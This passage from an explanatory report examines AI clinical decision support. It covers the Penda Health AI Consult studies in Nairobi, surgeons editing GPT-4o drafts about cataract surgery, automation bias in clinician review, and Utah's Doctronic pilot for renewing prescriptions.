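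Findings from databases are also the easiest to trace. A pharmacist who doubts one can read the source sentence and see whether the conclusion follows. With GAP, the pharmacist can see which facts the model received, but not whether they determined its answer, and a model wrote some of GAP's short texts. A fine-tuned model's "yes" comes from training on thousands of past prescriptions, so there is no single source to inspect.

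Each method suits a different fault. Graphs and databases mainly supply knowledge the model lacks, but they can also prevent it from misapplying knowledge when they show a drug's restriction next to the patient's condition. Fine-tuning can change a habit such as overprescribing, which a list of drug facts might not change. Developers can also combine methods, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they put a fixed limit on a trained model's scores.

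Missing patient information is harder to correct. GAP can use its graph to suggest questions, and in a small test with simulated patients it scored 0.63 for interviewing, compared with 0.51 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.78 for human experts. LAMO can only answer yes or no, so it can't ask questions. Zhu and colleagues' system can report that information is missing, but they didn't measure how reliably it does so. If nobody has recorded the Copenhagen woman's penicillin allergy, the link from pivmecillinam to penicillin won't help her unless the software asks about allergies when that entry is blank.

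## Clinicians and the model checking each other: the Nairobi clinics

A clinic can have a clinician and a model check each other's work instead of changing the model. Either the clinician makes the decisions and the model looks for mistakes, or the model writes a draft and the clinician corrects it.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tried the first arrangement. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice, instead of a doctor. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult, which had GPT-4o review the officers' notes while the patient was still at the clinic. The study took place in 15 clinics in early 2025 and covered almost 40,000 visits. (The paper gives the total as 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

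### When the tool interrupts

The software sent the notes to the model whenever an officer finished typing in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The reply took less than three seconds on average and came in one of three colours:

- **Green:** a tick, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell, meaning a moderate concern that the officer could read or ignore.
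- **Red:** a pop-up about a safety problem, which the officer had to acknowledge before continuing.

Even after a red alert, the officer could leave the decision unchanged.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

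The check could also catch missing patient information. If an officer had not recorded vital signs such as temperature and pulse, the tool was meant to give a red alert while the officer could still measure them. Penda had to limit these alerts, because red alerts about every gap in the patient's history came so often that officers might have started ignoring them.

### Fewer errors in the records

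Penda randomly chose half of the officers in each clinic to use the tool. To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results for March and April 2025, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

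| | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 14 |

History-taking improved the most, which is encouraging because models are often poor at asking about a patient's history. The reduction in testing errors is the least certain and could be as small as 1%. Treatment errors remained very common even with the tool, though the physicians counted faults such as missing advice to the patient as well as wrong drugs.

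The alerts had little effect until Penda persuaded officers to act on them. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, the share stayed at about 40%. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they were probably learning from it.

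Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians saw only the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. An officer who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would look better after a reminder to write it down. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

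The tool also made mistakes. One officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The model seems to have misapplied what it knew, since the reason for the injection was in the notes. Others asked for more Kenyan guidelines, which suggests that the model also lacked some knowledge.

### What happened to the patients

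Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and got answers for only about 39% of visits. Of the patients it reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of good prescribing. Patients given an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected.

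Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had the tool. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug. Two patients died. One was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the alert. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts.

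A team including three of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients do better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed more than 9,000 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

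Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a small improvement.

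The records did improve again. A panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But feverish patients received antibiotics almost as often with the tool (76%) as without it (79%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit may be too ingrained for an alert to change.

A large benefit to a few people may not show up in an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi named Njeri heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," said Njeri, who credits the tool. Such cases are rare in primary care, so a trial of this size could easily miss their effect. The researchers report that detecting a modest reduction in hospital stays and deaths would take more than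 100,000 patients.

### Doctors correcting a model's drafts

The model can also write the first draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how each was written.

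| | Written from scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft changed by instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Answers rated harmful, of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers based on drafts scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. The surgeons' own answers averaged only about 90 characters, which probably lowered their completeness scores. But patients did not rate the answers, and several surgeons thought patients would prefer a short one.

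Deletions were the most common kind of change, but some edits corrected serious mistakes. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, although they do use needles for some steps. Another advised patients to fast for six hours beforehand, which is a rule for general anaesthesia. These patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours. The surgeons also replaced dollars with rupees, used the local name for the operation and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. The researchers had not told the model that the patients were in India, so some of these corrections added information that the prompt could have included.

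Starting from the model's draft saved time mainly when the surgeon left it unchanged. Correcting a draft by hand took about as long as writing an answer from scratch, and correcting it by giving the model instructions took much longer. The surgeons had to read long drafts, find the faults and check that the model had followed their instructions. In five instances it had not followed them, for example by deleting the wrong sentence.

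### Does a clinician's review make the advice safe?

The argument for review is that a mistake reaches the patient only if both the model and the clinician miss it. If one draft in ten contains a dangerous error and the reviewer catches four out of five of these errors, one draft in 50 reaches the patient with a dangerous error. A clinician may also know the patient and the local practice, and is legally responsible for the advice.

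This calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert when drafts are fluent and usually right. The eye surgeons admitted that they did not always stay alert. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon reviewing it normally advised two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another surgeon said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." This tendency to defer to a machine, called automation bias, may also have affected the clinician in the NHS study, who agreed with the model more often than the model's own consistency would predict.

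Reviewers may also miss what a draft leaves out, which matters because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. When editing by hand, the surgeons added new content to only 14 of the 144 drafts, though many of the others may have needed no additions.

Review also takes time. Based on the published averages, the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. That may be enough to check an answer about swimming, but not advice for a patient on 15 medicines. The physicians who supervised AMIE's conversations in Boston watched all of them live, which a busy clinic would not have time to do.

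Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In the Nairobi trial, the panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if every decision to follow the advice fully was unjustified, in at least 439 of the 716 unjustified decisions the officer did not fully follow sound advice. The panel could also see the advice, which may have influenced its view. The problem is not limited to Nairobi, since the 101 physicians in the NOHARM study also left out many of GPT-5.4's useful suggestions.

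It seems safer for the clinician to decide first. Penda's officers had examined the patient and reached their own view before they saw the model's comments, so the model was less likely to influence that view. They could also ask the patient more questions, which someone approving a written draft often can't do. But neither the Nairobi studies nor the eye surgeons' study directly compared this order with having the model draft first, and a clinician who expects the software to catch mistakes may become less careful.

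### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew some prescriptions, at first with a physician's approval and later without it. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah has waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

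The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list. Its system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

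A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. The system compares this with a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the drug's effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent tests, and must pass complicated cases to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. Physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

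| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only the second and third phases would allow the system to renew a prescription before a clinician has seen it. The pilot had not reached either phase by 6 May 2026, the date of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

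In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This argument applies only to the first phase. The department also promised that the system would have to prove consistently safe before each move to a new phase.

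About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most in cases where the system and a physician had disagreed. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as about 1.2%.

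The main danger is missing patient information. A dispensing record shows what the pharmacy supplied but does not reliably include kidney tests, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision last week to stop the drug. The system has to get this information from the patient, who may not know or mention it. The policy office's memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free video or phone appointment, while allowing them to decline both.

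The office defends this partly by comparing the system with ordinary practice, where clinicians often approve renewals from a queue without much review of recent tests. The comparison is fair, and patients who cannot get a renewal may go without a drug they need. But the office concedes that recent test results matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

The approved list has about 190 drugs. According to the memorandum, it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office proposes that Doctronic must have recent blood tests on file before renewing apixaban or rivaroxaban, two anticoagulants on the list. The office also wants Doctronic to ask about bleeding before each of these renewals, and wants flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, removed from the list.

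Responsibility also becomes less clear once physicians stop checking each renewal. Under the agreement, Utah will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the system decided, even if the clinician had no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue Doctronic. Its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the policy office has proposed that the company delete that clause.
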